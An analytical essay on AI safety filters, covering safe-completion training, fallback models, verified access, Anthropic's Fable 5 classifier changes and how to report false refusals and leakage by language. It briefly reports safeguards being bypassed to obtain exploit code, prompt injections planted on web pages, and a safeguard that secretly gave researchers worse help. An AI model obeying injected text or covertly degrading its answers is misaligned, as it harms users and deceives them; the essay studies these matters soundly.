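OpenAI turned the partial answer into a training method called safe completion, which it used for GPT-5 in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) compares two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, one of which sounded slightly more suspicious. OpenAI's earlier model o3, which had learned either to comply or to refuse, refused the more suspicious request and answered the other in full. GPT-5 withheld the figures even from the innocent-sounding version, and offered a checklist of things to ask the manufacturer and a circuit template with the numbers left blank.

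The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In a second stage, two other models score each of its responses from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness h and one for safety s. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

A detailed recipe for something dangerous might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and receive a reward of 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and receive 0.1. A general explanation with scores of 0.6 and 1 would receive 0.6, so the model learns to give that kind of answer.

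This formula has no cost ratio. A borderline response with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 earns 0.45, which is more than a perfectly safe refusal earns if its helpfulness is 0.4. The safety score therefore has to reflect how serious the harm is. OpenAI scores severe violations 0 and minor ones between 0 and 1.

OpenAI also changed the test in its policy on crime from whether the user was seeking advice on wrongdoing to whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, a broad overview of how car thieves work is now acceptable.

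Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. They trained two models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model broke the policy less often than the other model on dual-use prompts, which have both good and bad uses, and about as often on the rest. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but those two models differ in many ways besides their safety training.

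People who had not seen OpenAI's policy then compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

| | Refusal training | Safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons won on helpfulness | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The unsafe responses also became milder. On prompts related to biological risks, 43% of o3's unsafe responses could have done moderate or serious harm, compared with 15% of GPT-5's. A leakage rate that weights every unsafe response equally would not show this improvement.

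The gain in helpfulness is harder to interpret. On malicious prompts, the safe-completion model scored more than a point higher on a four-point scale. But a bare refusal scores 1 on that scale, and safety advice that doesn't help with the user's task scores 2, so much of the gain could come from more considerate refusals. The study reports no false refusal rate. A licensed firework technician who needs to know the current for an igniter gets a polite answer from GPT-5 that leaves out the current, and people could disagree about whether that counts as a refusal.

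Anthropic moved in the same direction as OpenAI. Yuan and colleagues note that it had already reported preferring responses that were both within policy and more helpful when it trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

### Fallback to a weaker model

Safe completion requires the model to identify the dangerous parts of its own answer, whereas fallback only requires a classifier to recognise the subject. The classifier is enough because the provider relies on the second model having too little knowledge to help an attacker much.

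The effect of a flag on the user depends on the product. According to Anthropic, its apps switch automatically from Claude Fable 5 to an Opus model and notify the user. Developers who connect their own software to Fable get a refusal unless they have turned fallback on. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that they have to do this for every request. Features such as retry buttons often build their own requests and can leave the setting out. The same false positive can therefore leave one user with a slightly worse answer and another with no answer, because of a line of code that neither can see.

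Tests of Fable 5 give some idea of how much fallback helps users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports results from Vals AI, an independent tester, on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable scored 93% with fallback to Opus 4.8 and 56% when Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure. On exam questions, then, users lose much less from fallback than from a refusal. They may lose more from fallback on long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests extended work, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable finished itself and 17.6% for tasks that switched to Opus partway, though the second group may have been harder.

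The weaker fallback model can also be easier to attack. In Anthropic's browser tests of Fable 5.1, attackers planted text on web pages to hijack the model, and 21 of the 29 successful attacks were against the fallback model.

### Verified access

A provider can seek information about a user that isn't in the request. A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner can type the same sentence, but a university's personnel office can confirm that the researcher works there.

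Verification helps mainly because a smaller share of requests from verified users is harmful. At a cost ratio of 1,000, the best threshold for Language A is 0.73, which refuses 23% of harmless requests. Suppose only one in 10,000 requests from verified users is harmful, instead of one in 100. Their best threshold is then 2.27, which refuses 1.2% of their harmless requests. Even if a malicious expert would do twice as much damage with an answer, the best threshold would refuse only 2.1% of verified users' harmless requests.

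These figures depend on keeping attackers out of verified accounts. If one request in 1,000 from those accounts is harmful, perhaps because criminals have started buying stolen logins, the false refusal rate at a cost ratio of 1,000 rises back to 6.7%.

Anthropic runs a Life Sciences Verification Program, which it says gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. It also has a Cyber Verification Program for security work. The Context (2026) compares the cyber program with OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and describes both as requiring an identity check for access to stronger capabilities.

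One drawback is that users lose some privacy. They have to prove their identity, and for its most capable models Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days, including that of business customers and people who never applied for anything. Anthropic says that it uses the data only for safety and that it logs every time an employee looks at it. The ARC Prize Foundation still declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it would have had to hand over its private questions.

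Verification also takes time to set up. In June 2026, Anthropic planned to admit a small number of biology researchers within weeks. In September, it was offering Mythos 5.1 with looser biology safeguards to vetted life scientists, but was still promising the model "in the near future" to members of the Cyber Verification Program. Until a programme opens, the professionals it is meant for get the public threshold, which suits them worst.

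The people least able to pass a check may be the ones with the fewest alternatives. A student, a freelance security researcher or a biologist at a small institute abroad can have a good reason to ask but no document that an American company can verify. Nationality can matter too. When Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 after a suspension in June, it began with some organisations in the United States.

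### Guessing a user's age

Whether a request counts as harmful can depend on the user's age, which most chatbots don't know. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it would estimate whether each ChatGPT user was under 18 and apply its under-18 settings when it was unsure. An adult given those settings by mistake could remove them by proving their age.

The same cost rule applies here, with q as the probability that the user is a minor. Suppose that 10% of users are minors and that treating a minor as an adult is ten times as bad as the reverse. The provider should apply the stricter settings when q is at least 1/11, or 9.1%. If the age predictor scores adults 0 on average and minors 2, with a standard deviation of 1, this cutoff places 17% of adults under the stricter settings and misses 15% of minors. Because adults outnumber minors nine to one, adults make up 64% of the people under the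 stricter settings.

When a provider mistakes adults for minors, giving them a quick way to prove their age reduces the harm, so the provider can use a lower threshold, as with fallback. But this helps only adults who have an accepted document or are willing to send a photograph of their face. For other adults, the mistake affects every later conversation instead of a single request. All users also give up some privacy, because the provider has to analyse everyone's behaviour to find the minors.

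The age predictor could also make different errors in different populations. An adult writing in a second language uses shorter words and simpler sentences, which might look like a teenager's writing. A provider would need to check the predictor by language, as it does its safety filter.

### Claude Fable 5 from June to September 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with deliberately strict classifiers. They covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to train competing models on Claude's output, and work on building frontier AI models. Anthropic said it had put robustness and coverage first so it could launch sooner, and would improve precision afterwards.

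At launch, Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. A session can contain many requests, so this is not a false refusal rate. In independent tests, Vals AI found that Fable refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, and Agents' Last Exam reported refusals on about 35% of its tasks. These figures can all be right, because most people rarely ask about biology or hacking.

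One of Fable's safeguards at first gave users less effective help, without telling them, when it detected work on building frontier AI models. After an outcry, Anthropic replaced this within two days with a visible fallback. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company as saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". A hidden false positive is worse for the user than an open refusal, because the user may rely on the poor answer and has no reason to look for a better one. The provider also gets no complaints to learn from.

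On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody. Fable returned on 1 July with an extra classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

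The cost rule gives little support for this change if Anthropic's account is right. The company found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. A refusal prevents little harm when the attacker can get the answer elsewhere, and preventing so little harm justifies few extra false refusals. The government may have seen the risk differently, and Anthropic also had a suspended product to bring back.

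Anthropic also explains there that it deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, which amounts to a low threshold. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier launch.

After the biology update on 7 August, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fallbacks on all subjects together fell by 67% on Claude.ai but only 7% on the developer platform. If biology fallbacks fell equally on both and nothing else changed, biology had accounted for about 79% of fallbacks on Claude.ai and 8% on the developer platform before the update. The update therefore helped people asking an app about their blood tests much more than it helped developers, most of whose fallbacks must have had other causes.

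Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September and, according to Anthropic, kept Fable 5's biology safeguards but changed its cybersecurity ones. Anyone may now ask it to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, because attackers more often have only those. Anthropic widened the safety margin again because the model was better at hacking, yet expected significantly fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Fable 5.1 still blocks more defensive work than the less capable Opus 5, as one would expect if a leak from a stronger model does more harm.

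### Better classifiers or looser ones?

A provider can cut false refusals by 85% by raising the threshold, without improving its classifier. Suppose a biology filter works like Language A's at a cost ratio of 1,000, with a false refusal rate of 23.3% and a leakage rate of 1.2%. Raising the threshold from 0.73 to 1.81 lowers false refusals to 3.5% but raises leakage to about 12%. A better classifier could reach the same 3.5% with no extra leakage if it increased the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests from 3 to about 4.1. Users could not tell the two changes apart, and a press release about fallbacks could describe either.

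A third possibility is that the provider changed its mind about what to block. If it decides that questions about lab results should not trigger the filter, fallbacks decrease even though the classifier is no better at recognising danger.

The August update, as Anthropic describes it, both improved the classifier and moved the threshold. The company rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt harmless uses in detail, retrained it on new data, and says it became better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. Its diagram also shows the boundary moving so that the safety margin shrinks. Retraining on more detailed rules probably did improve the classifier, but Anthropic doesn't report how often the new version misses harmful and dual-use research. It says only that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on such research. "Generally" could mean 99% or 90%, and for biological weapons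 that difference matters more than the 85%.

The evidence for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers is better, because Anthropic tested both kinds of error. The classifiers caught every example in a set of harmful requests and blocked defensive coding significantly less than Fable 5's did. In a separate test, an automated attacker that could rewind and try again up to 400 times succeeded about as often against Fable 5.1 (4.5%) as against Fable 5 (4.6%). If Anthropic had only raised the threshold, the attacker should have done better. Part of the drop in blocking comes from Anthropic's decision to allow vulnerability searches in source code, but that decision does not explain why the classifiers also block routine work such as secure coding and patching less.

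Once a classifier catches every harmful request in a test, the test can't show whether the next version is better or worse. The share it would miss in live traffic also depends on how closely the test examples resemble what attackers send. Without its classifiers, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. The underlying model may have become more lenient, which would leave more for the classifiers to catch.

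For biology, Anthropic could settle the question by running the June and August classifiers on the same harmful, dual-use and harmless requests, including disguised ones. It would set both to flag the same share of the harmless requests, then publish the share of harmful ones that each misses. If the August version misses fewer, it is a better classifier. Anthropic would have to use the same labels for both and separately count the requests it used to consider dual-use and now considers harmless. Otherwise, a policy change would look like an improvement in accuracy.

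## How should both errors be reported?

A provider should report the false refusal rate and the leakage rate together for each language. Either rate alone can make the language that the filter handles worst look the best treated. Suppose the provider adds Language D, another invented population, where the filter barely distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Harmless requests score −0.5 on average and harmful ones 0, again with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2 in every language.

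| | False refusal rate | Leakage rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language D | 0.6% | 97.7% | 0.638 |
| Language A | 2.3% | 15.9% | 0.983 |
| Language B | 6.7% | 50.0% | 0.856 |

The filter rarely refuses speakers of D because it recognises almost nothing they write, as happened with the guard models that Sabadin and colleagues tested on romanised Hindi. Anyone who saw only the first column would wrongly conclude that these speakers get the best service.

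Reporting leakage alone is just as misleading. If an update added four points to every score in D, leakage there would fall to 2.3%, the lowest of the three, while the filter refused 93% of harmless requests. Leakage can also mislead in comparisons between models. tairc's *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* cites OR-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of 25 models, where many of the models that looked safest were refusing more of everything. The correlation between how often models refused toxic prompts and how often they refused harmless prompts on sensitive subjects was 0.878.

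### What to report for each language

For each language, a provider should publish:

- the threshold, and the probability of harm it corresponds to
- both error rates, each with a 95% interval and the number of cases behind it
- AUC, which shows how well the filter ranks requests wherever the threshold is
- the leakage rate at a stated false refusal budget, such as 1%
- the share of responses that neither refuse nor help

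An outsider learns little from the raw threshold but can use the probability to work out the provider's cost ratio. Unusable responses need to be reported separately from refusals, because a model that answers a harmless question in Somali with gibberish has not refused it.

Sabadin and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals for the error rates. The textbook interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), has no width at all when a test finds no errors, which makes a small test look perfectly certain. Wilson's version, with z = 1.96, is

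[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If a provider tests 50 harmful requests and none leaks, this gives a range from 0 to 7.1%.

The figures also need a label describing what was tested. tairc's list includes the model version, date, system prompt, policy version, number of repeated runs and scoring method. The system prompt can matter a good deal. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through its developer platform without a system prompt. tairc also recommends showing severe failures separately, since an average over thousands of well-handled minor requests can hide a few dangerous answers.

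### How large a gap chance produces

People will look at the top and bottom of any table of languages a provider publishes. Sabadin and colleagues propose reporting the gap between the best- and worst-served languages as a headline figure, but they warn that some gap will appear even if the filter treats every language identically.

Suppose the true error rate is 10% in each of ten languages, and the provider tests 100 cases per language. Each measured rate then has a standard error of 3 percentage points. On average, the highest of the ten measured rates is about 1.54 standard errors above the true rate and the lowest is about 1.54 below it, so the expected gap between them is about 9.2 points. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, that chance alone produced in simulations.

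| Cases per language | 2 languages | 10 languages | 20 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 9.2 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 2.4 | 6.5 | 7.9 |
| 400 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| 800 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

A provider that adds languages to its report will therefore tend to find a larger gap, even if its service has not become less equal.

A bootstrap, the obvious way to show this uncertainty, works for many statistics but not for a maximum minus a minimum. The analyst resamples the cases from each language's results with replacement, recalculates the gap, repeats this many times and reports the middle 95% of the gaps. But chance has already spread out the measured rates, and resampling spreads them further. In the example with ten equal languages, the resampled gaps would average about 13 points, although the true gap is zero. The interval also can't extend below zero, because a gap can't be negative. In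 the simulations by Sabadin and colleagues, the bootstrap interval never included a true gap of zero, and it included a true gap of 10 points only 64% to 76% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

They recommend a permutation test instead. The analyst pools all 1,000 results, shuffles them and assigns 100 to each language, so any gap between the languages is due to chance. After several thousand shuffles, the average gap is what the provider should expect if it served every language equally, and the p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one. In this example, a 12-point gap would be unremarkable, because chance produces one at least that large more than one time in ten.

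Test cases are often variations on one sentence, and a filter that misses one variation will probably miss the others, so the analyst has to shuffle whole groups of related cases. The hate-speech tests had only about 20 templates of implicit hate per language, which made the gap expected by chance about 1.7 times as large as with unrelated cases. Writing more variations on the same 20 templates would hardly have reduced that gap.

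By this test, PolyGuard's false-flag rates differed no more than chance would produce. But its miss rates differed by 39.3 points between the best and worst languages, when chance would have produced 12.7. Fewer than one shuffle in a thousand produced a gap that large.

A test with too few cases can miss a real difference between languages, so a large p-value does not show that a provider serves them equally. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that about 200 cases per language give an 80% chance of detecting one language whose error rate is 20% when the others' is 10%. With ten languages of 200 cases each, chance produces a gap above roughly 10 points only one time in 20, while a real shortfall of 10 points typically produces a measured gap of about 13. To detect a shortfall half as large, the provider has to halve the random error, which takes four times as many cases, or about 800 per language.

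These sample sizes apply to each comparison separately. A provider that reports two errors for five kinds of harm in ten languages has 100 error rates to estimate, which takes 20,000 cases at 200 per rate or 80,000 at 800.

The worst language's measured error rate is likely due partly to chance, so its true rate is probably a little lower. A provider can check this by testing that language again with new cases. A provider can also report the variance in error rates across all the languages instead of comparing only the two extremes, using the correction for sampling noise that Kristian Lum and colleagues proposed in 2022.

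### Why AUC is not enough

Safety filters usually run at a low false refusal rate, and AUC depends little on how they perform there. AUC is the share of harmful requests caught, averaged over all false refusal rates from 0 to 100%, so the range below 1% gets only a hundredth of the weight.

Language A's filter has an AUC of 0.983 and catches 75% of harmful requests with a false refusal budget of 1%. Another filter could have the same AUC and catch none with the same budget. This would happen if it scored 98.3% of harmless requests below every harmful one and the other 1.7%, perhaps those from chemists, above every harmful one. To stay within the 1% budget, its threshold would have to sit among that 1.7%, above all the harmful requests.

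A more common problem is a guard that gives nearly every request one of two scores. Suppose it gives the top score to 85% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, and zero to the rest. Its AUC is a respectable 0.875, but no threshold refuses 1% of harmless requests, because all flagged requests have the same score. The provider could stay within its 1% limit only by refusing a random tenth of the flagged requests, which would catch 8.5% of harmful ones.

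Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found this problem in a real guard that judges text and images and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. On harmful answers, its F1 score was 76.6%, compared with 77.3% for ResponseGuard, which Na built to give a verdict without written reasoning. But 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were at zero or one. When its false-positive rate was limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful content it catches. By the time such a guard finishes its reasoning, its verdict is already settled, so the score no longer shows which cases were close.

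The study covers one reasoning guard and one family of benchmarks, and Na gives no figure for ResponseGuard at the same budget. Still, the result agrees with Ovalle and colleagues' findings on Iris and DeepSeek. A provider should publish leakage at a budget close to the one it uses, because a filter that does well at 5% may do badly at 0.1%.

### Requests, sessions and users

The same filter can have a false refusal rate of 0.1% or 26%, depending on whether the provider counts requests or sessions. Suppose the filter wrongly refuses one harmless request in 1,000, and refusals are independent. The chance that a session of n harmless requests includes at least one false refusal is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 26% when n is 300.

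| Requests in the session | Sessions with a false refusal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |

A person asking about a recipe might send five requests. An AI agent that repairs software for several hours might make 300 calls to the model, and the filter checks each one. If 99% of sessions are short chats and 1% are agent runs of that length, 0.75% of all sessions are interrupted. The provider can truthfully report that fewer than 1% of sessions are affected, even though a quarter of agent runs are interrupted. An interruption may also do more harm in an agent run, because it can waste hours of earlier work.

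Heloir Yan, in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, makes this objection to Anthropic's statement that safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of Fable 5's sessions. Fable's refusal rate of about 35% on the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam supports the objection. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the switch to a weaker model during those tasks appeared in a separate log event, not in the response, so a developer counting refusals from responses would have missed it.

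The calculation overstates the risk for most agents, because false refusals cluster by subject. An agent working on a recipe website may never trigger the filter, while one repairing a firewall may trigger it repeatedly. Providers have records of real sessions, so they can publish the measured rate by session length instead of the calculated one.

Clustering matters for users too. If 100,000 people each send 100 harmless requests a month, a false refusal rate of 0.1% means 10,000 false refusals. If these were spread at random, they would affect about 9.5% of users, nearly all of them once or twice. But they could all fall on 1,000 nurses and chemists, ten each. The rate per request is the same in both cases, so a provider should also publish the share of users who had several false refusals in a month.

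A filter that checks an answer after each sentence, as the answer appears, has many chances to make an error. When Na ran ResponseGuard this way, it interrupted 95% of harmful answers before they finished and 28.5% of harmless ones. The share of harmless sentences that triggered it would be smaller, but a reader still loses the rest of the answer when it is interrupted.

### Translated and native tests

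A test translated from English can give a very different leakage rate from a test that reflects how people use the language. Akinode and colleagues translated 100 harmful prompts from an existing benchmark into Swahili, and GPT-5.2 answered none of them. They also adapted the same prompts to include African exams, cities and institutions before translating them, and GPT-5.2 answered 11. The Wilson intervals, 0 to 3.7% and 6.3% to 18.6%, do not overlap.

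The new wording accounts for part of the increase, because the same change raised leakage in English from 1% to 7%. But a provider that tested only translations would have concluded that GPT-5.2 leaked slightly less in Swahili than in English.

Translated tests put the same request to the model in every language, so a difference in results is more likely to come from the model than from the test. Requests that native speakers write from scratch are closer to real use, but one language's set may be harder than another's. A provider should use both and report them separately. Even the African prompts in this study were not fully native, since people wrote them in English and native speakers then corrected and localised machine translations.

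The judge that scores the responses can also introduce differences between languages. GPT-4.1, the judge that Akinode and colleagues used, was less reliable in Amharic than in Swahili, and so were two newer judges. Average agreement with native speakers was 65% for GPT-4.1, 68% for Claude Opus 5 and 69.5% for Gemini 3.5. A report that relies on a model as judge should state how often the model agrees with native speakers in each language, or readers may mistake the judge's errors for the filter's.

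### What platforms must report in Europe

European Union law already requires the largest social media companies to report moderation errors by language. Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires companies that moderate content automatically to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated systems. Article 42 requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to break these indicators down by each official language of the member states.

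*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) turned this into a standard form, which the largest platforms first used for the second half of 2025. It has fields for accuracy, precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (1 minus the leakage rate), but none for the false-positive rate, an uncertainty interval or the number of cases tested. The 24 official languages also leave out Arabic and Turkish, which many people in the EU speak.

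Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined what eight platforms filed.

| Platform | Breakdown | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 24 languages | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 24 languages | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 22 languages | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| X | 7 languages | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
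| Snapchat | by country | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | by country | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube (user content) | by country | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| Pinterest | none | 92% | 96% | 93% |

(In another passage, Trujillo and colleagues say that LinkedIn reported by country.) Snapchat explained that it does not generally track the language of posts.

YouTube's figures show why accuracy is a poor measure. If all three figures describe the same posts, about 1.1% of posts broke the rules, and the system missed nearly all of the posts that did. A system that never flagged anything would have been just as accurate. YouTube may have defined recall differently from the other platforms, but readers can't tell from the recall figure.

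Snapchat's figures cannot all describe the same set of posts. With 94% precision and 95% recall, there are about 6.4 false flags and 5.3 misses for every 100 correct flags, so accuracy must be at least 89.6%. The company may have averaged figures from different countries or systems. TikTok's figures are possible only if about 96% of the posts in its test broke the rules and the system flagged about 60% of the rest. Such a test would be a poor basis for estimating how often TikTok removes ordinary posts by mistake. If platforms had to publish four counts (correct flags, false flags, misses and harmless posts left alone), anyone could calculate all these measures and see what kind of sample they came from.

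Outsiders also need a way to check the figures. YouTube reported taking 29.95 million actions on its own initiative against user content for breaking its terms, but Trujillo and colleagues found only 170,000 in the public database where platforms must record such decisions. Article 37 of the Act requires independent audits, which Zornetta (2026) considers one of its most significant innovations because platforms' disclosures have long been unverifiable.

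### What AI developers disclose

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot with duties under this part of the Act. It had a reported 159 million monthly users in the EU (The Next Web, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, 2026). OpenAI has to comply by January 2027 (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, 2026).

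The EU's Digital Services Act may not produce error rates by language for ChatGPT. Article 42, as given in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, applies the language breakdown to very large online platforms, but the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine. It is also unclear whether refusing a request counts as content moderation, a term the Act's drafters wrote with posts and listings in mind.

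For now, what users learn about a chatbot's errors depends largely on what its developer chooses to publish. Anthropic often reports both errors, even when one has got worse. For example, it reported that in cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. At least part of the change was therefore greater caution. Readers would need AUC, or leakage at a fixed false refusal rate, to know whether Sonnet 5 had also become better at telling malicious requests from harmless ones. For a model that refuses in its own words and produces no score, a developer can approximate these measures by testing it under several system prompts, from lenient to strict.

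### Would publication help attackers?

Security staff may object that a report like this would show attackers where the filter is weakest. The threshold is of little use to attackers, because they can't see the scores of their own requests. Leakage by language is more useful, because an attacker who learned that the filter misses 16% of harmful requests in Language A and 50% in Language B would write in B.

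Even without the report, a determined attacker can find out which language has the weaker filter. Twenty harmful requests in each language would be enough, since they would produce about three answers in A and ten in B. Speakers of B, who want to know how well the filter protects them, and customers deciding whether to buy it can't easily run such a test. Secrecy also removes much of the pressure on the provider to improve the filter in B.

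The objection is stronger for the most serious harms. Testing a filter takes time and can get an account suspended, so publishing a weakness in how it handles biological weapons requests could spare an attacker that time and risk. For these subjects, a provider can give the full figures to auditors and regulators and publish only whether it met its limit on leakage in every language. European law similarly lets a company remove details from the public versions of its risk assessments and audit reports if they would create significant security vulnerabilities, but the company must send regulators the complete text. For scams, insults and most other harms, the provider can publish everything, perhaps after taking a few months to fix the worst problems.

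### A sample report

This invented report covers Languages A and B at a shared threshold of 2.

- System: filter version 4.2 with the standard system prompt, tested in November 2026
- Unit: one request
- Harmless cases: a random sample of October traffic
- Harmful cases: written by native speakers, excluding weapons
- Labels: two native speakers per case, with a third to settle disagreements

| | Language A | Language B |
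|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm at the threshold, if 1% of requests are harmful | 4.3% | 3.0% |
| Harmless cases refused | 91 of 4,000 | 67 of 1,000 |
| False refusal rate (95% interval) | 2.3% (1.9–2.8%) | 6.7% (5.3–8.4%) |
| Harmful cases answered | 127 of 800 | 100 of 200 |
| Leakage rate (95% interval) | 15.9% (13.5–18.6%) | 50.0% (43.1–56.9%) |
| AUC (95% interval) | 0.983 (0.979–0.987) | 0.856 (0.828–0.884) |
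| Leakage at a 1% false refusal budget (95% interval) | 25.0% (22.1–28.1%) | 79.5% (73.4–84.5%) |
| Harmless requests that got an unusable response (95% interval) | 1.0% (0.7–1.4%) | 12.0% (10.1–14.2%) |

| | Gap between A and B | Gap expected by chance | Permutation p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| False refusal rate | 4.4 points | 0.5 points | below 0.001 |
| Leakage rate | 34.1 points | 2.6 points | below 0.001 |

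With false refusals held at 1% in both languages, the share of harmful cases that the filter lets through is still more than three times as high in B. The intervals for that comparison are slightly too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty about where the 1% threshold falls. That uncertainty is greater in B, where only ten of the 1,000 harmless cases score above the threshold.

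## Who should bear the errors that remain?

The provider should pay for most of the remaining errors, because it can usually reduce them more cheaply than anyone else. At present, most of the losses fall on users whose harmless requests the filter refuses and on people harmed by answers it should have blocked. Legal philosophers ask the same question about accidents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Tort Law* describes a choice between leaving the losses from misfortune with the victims, spreading them across the community and shifting them to those responsible.

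### Who pays now

A deployer is a company that builds a product on the provider's model.

| | Filter refuses a harmless request | Filter lets a harmful one through |
|---|---|---|
| User | Loses the answer, and often time or privacy in trying to get it | Can be the victim, for example of a crash diet |
| Other people | A patient or customer goes without help | A scam takes their savings, or an attack injures them |
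| Wider public | Research slows down and software flaws stay open | Police, hospitals and taxpayers deal with the damage |
| Deployer | Its product fails, and it may still pay for the request | It may lose customers or face a lawsuit |
| Human reviewer | Reads appeals | Reads the worst material |
| Provider | Loses some customers | May face a lawsuit or new regulation |

In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), the blogger ./techtipsy, a senior product engineer, describes asking Claude Code to look for security weaknesses in a product he works on. It found one that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. To get an exemption from the safeguards, he would have had to wait several business days, give up any exemption from data retention and send in an identity document. Applicants also have to attest to their security controls, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards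 on Claude*. He complains that criminals avoid the process by using open models with the safeguards removed. This is one angry post, and a filter can't easily tell a product's owner from an intruder, but it shows how much work a false refusal can leave to the user.

When a model answers a harmful request, the victim may not speak the language it was written in. Someone can write in Language B to get a scam letter in English, and a nerve agent can kill people anywhere.

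### What each rule costs

The table compares four ways of setting the thresholds, with 100,000 requests in each language. A false refusal counts as one unit and a leak as 100.

| Rule | Threshold in A | Threshold in B | False refusals in B | Leaks in B | A's total | B's total | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared threshold | 2.00 | 2.00 | 6,614 | 500 | 18,100 | 56,600 | 74,700 |
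| Equal false refusal | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2,252 | 691 | 18,100 | 71,400 | 89,500 |
| Equal leakage | 2.00 | 1.00 | 30,545 | 159 | 18,100 | 46,400 | 64,500 |
| Least total cost | 1.50 | 1.24 | 22,636 | 225 | 13,300 | 45,100 | 58,400 |

The equal false refusal rule does the most overall harm to speakers of B. It cuts their refusals to a third, but it lets through 191 more harmful requests than the shared threshold does.

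The first three rules look worse here than they need to because they keep A's threshold at 2, which is too lenient for a cost ratio of 100. A shared threshold of 1.36 would bring the total error cost to 59,100 units, almost as low as with the least-cost thresholds. The total would be 64,200 with the best common false refusal rate, 13.6%, and 64,100 with the best common leakage rate, 13.4%. Equalizing either rate therefore raises the total about 10% above the minimum, a much smaller increase than in the first table.

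Making B's filter work as well as A's would save 31,800 units, far more than the provider could save by choosing between these rules once each is set sensibly.

B's total includes all the harm from leaks in B, whoever suffers it. Compared with a shared threshold of 2, the least-cost threshold adds about 16,000 false refusals in B and prevents 275 leaks, which would have caused 27,500 units of harm. Speakers of B bear the added refusals, so they benefit overall only if at least 58% of the prevented harm would have fallen on them. If the leaks would mostly have hurt other people, speakers of B are being refused mainly to protect others, and they have a good claim to something in return, such as free review of their refusals.

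### Least total cost

The argument for minimising total loss assumes that a lost answer matters equally in every language, that a cost ratio can put refusals and leaks on one scale, and that a smaller total loss is better. These premises lead to thresholds of 1.50 and 1.24.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected that utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons. A nurse who gets a refusal in B does not benefit when someone else avoids a scam, even if total harm is lower.

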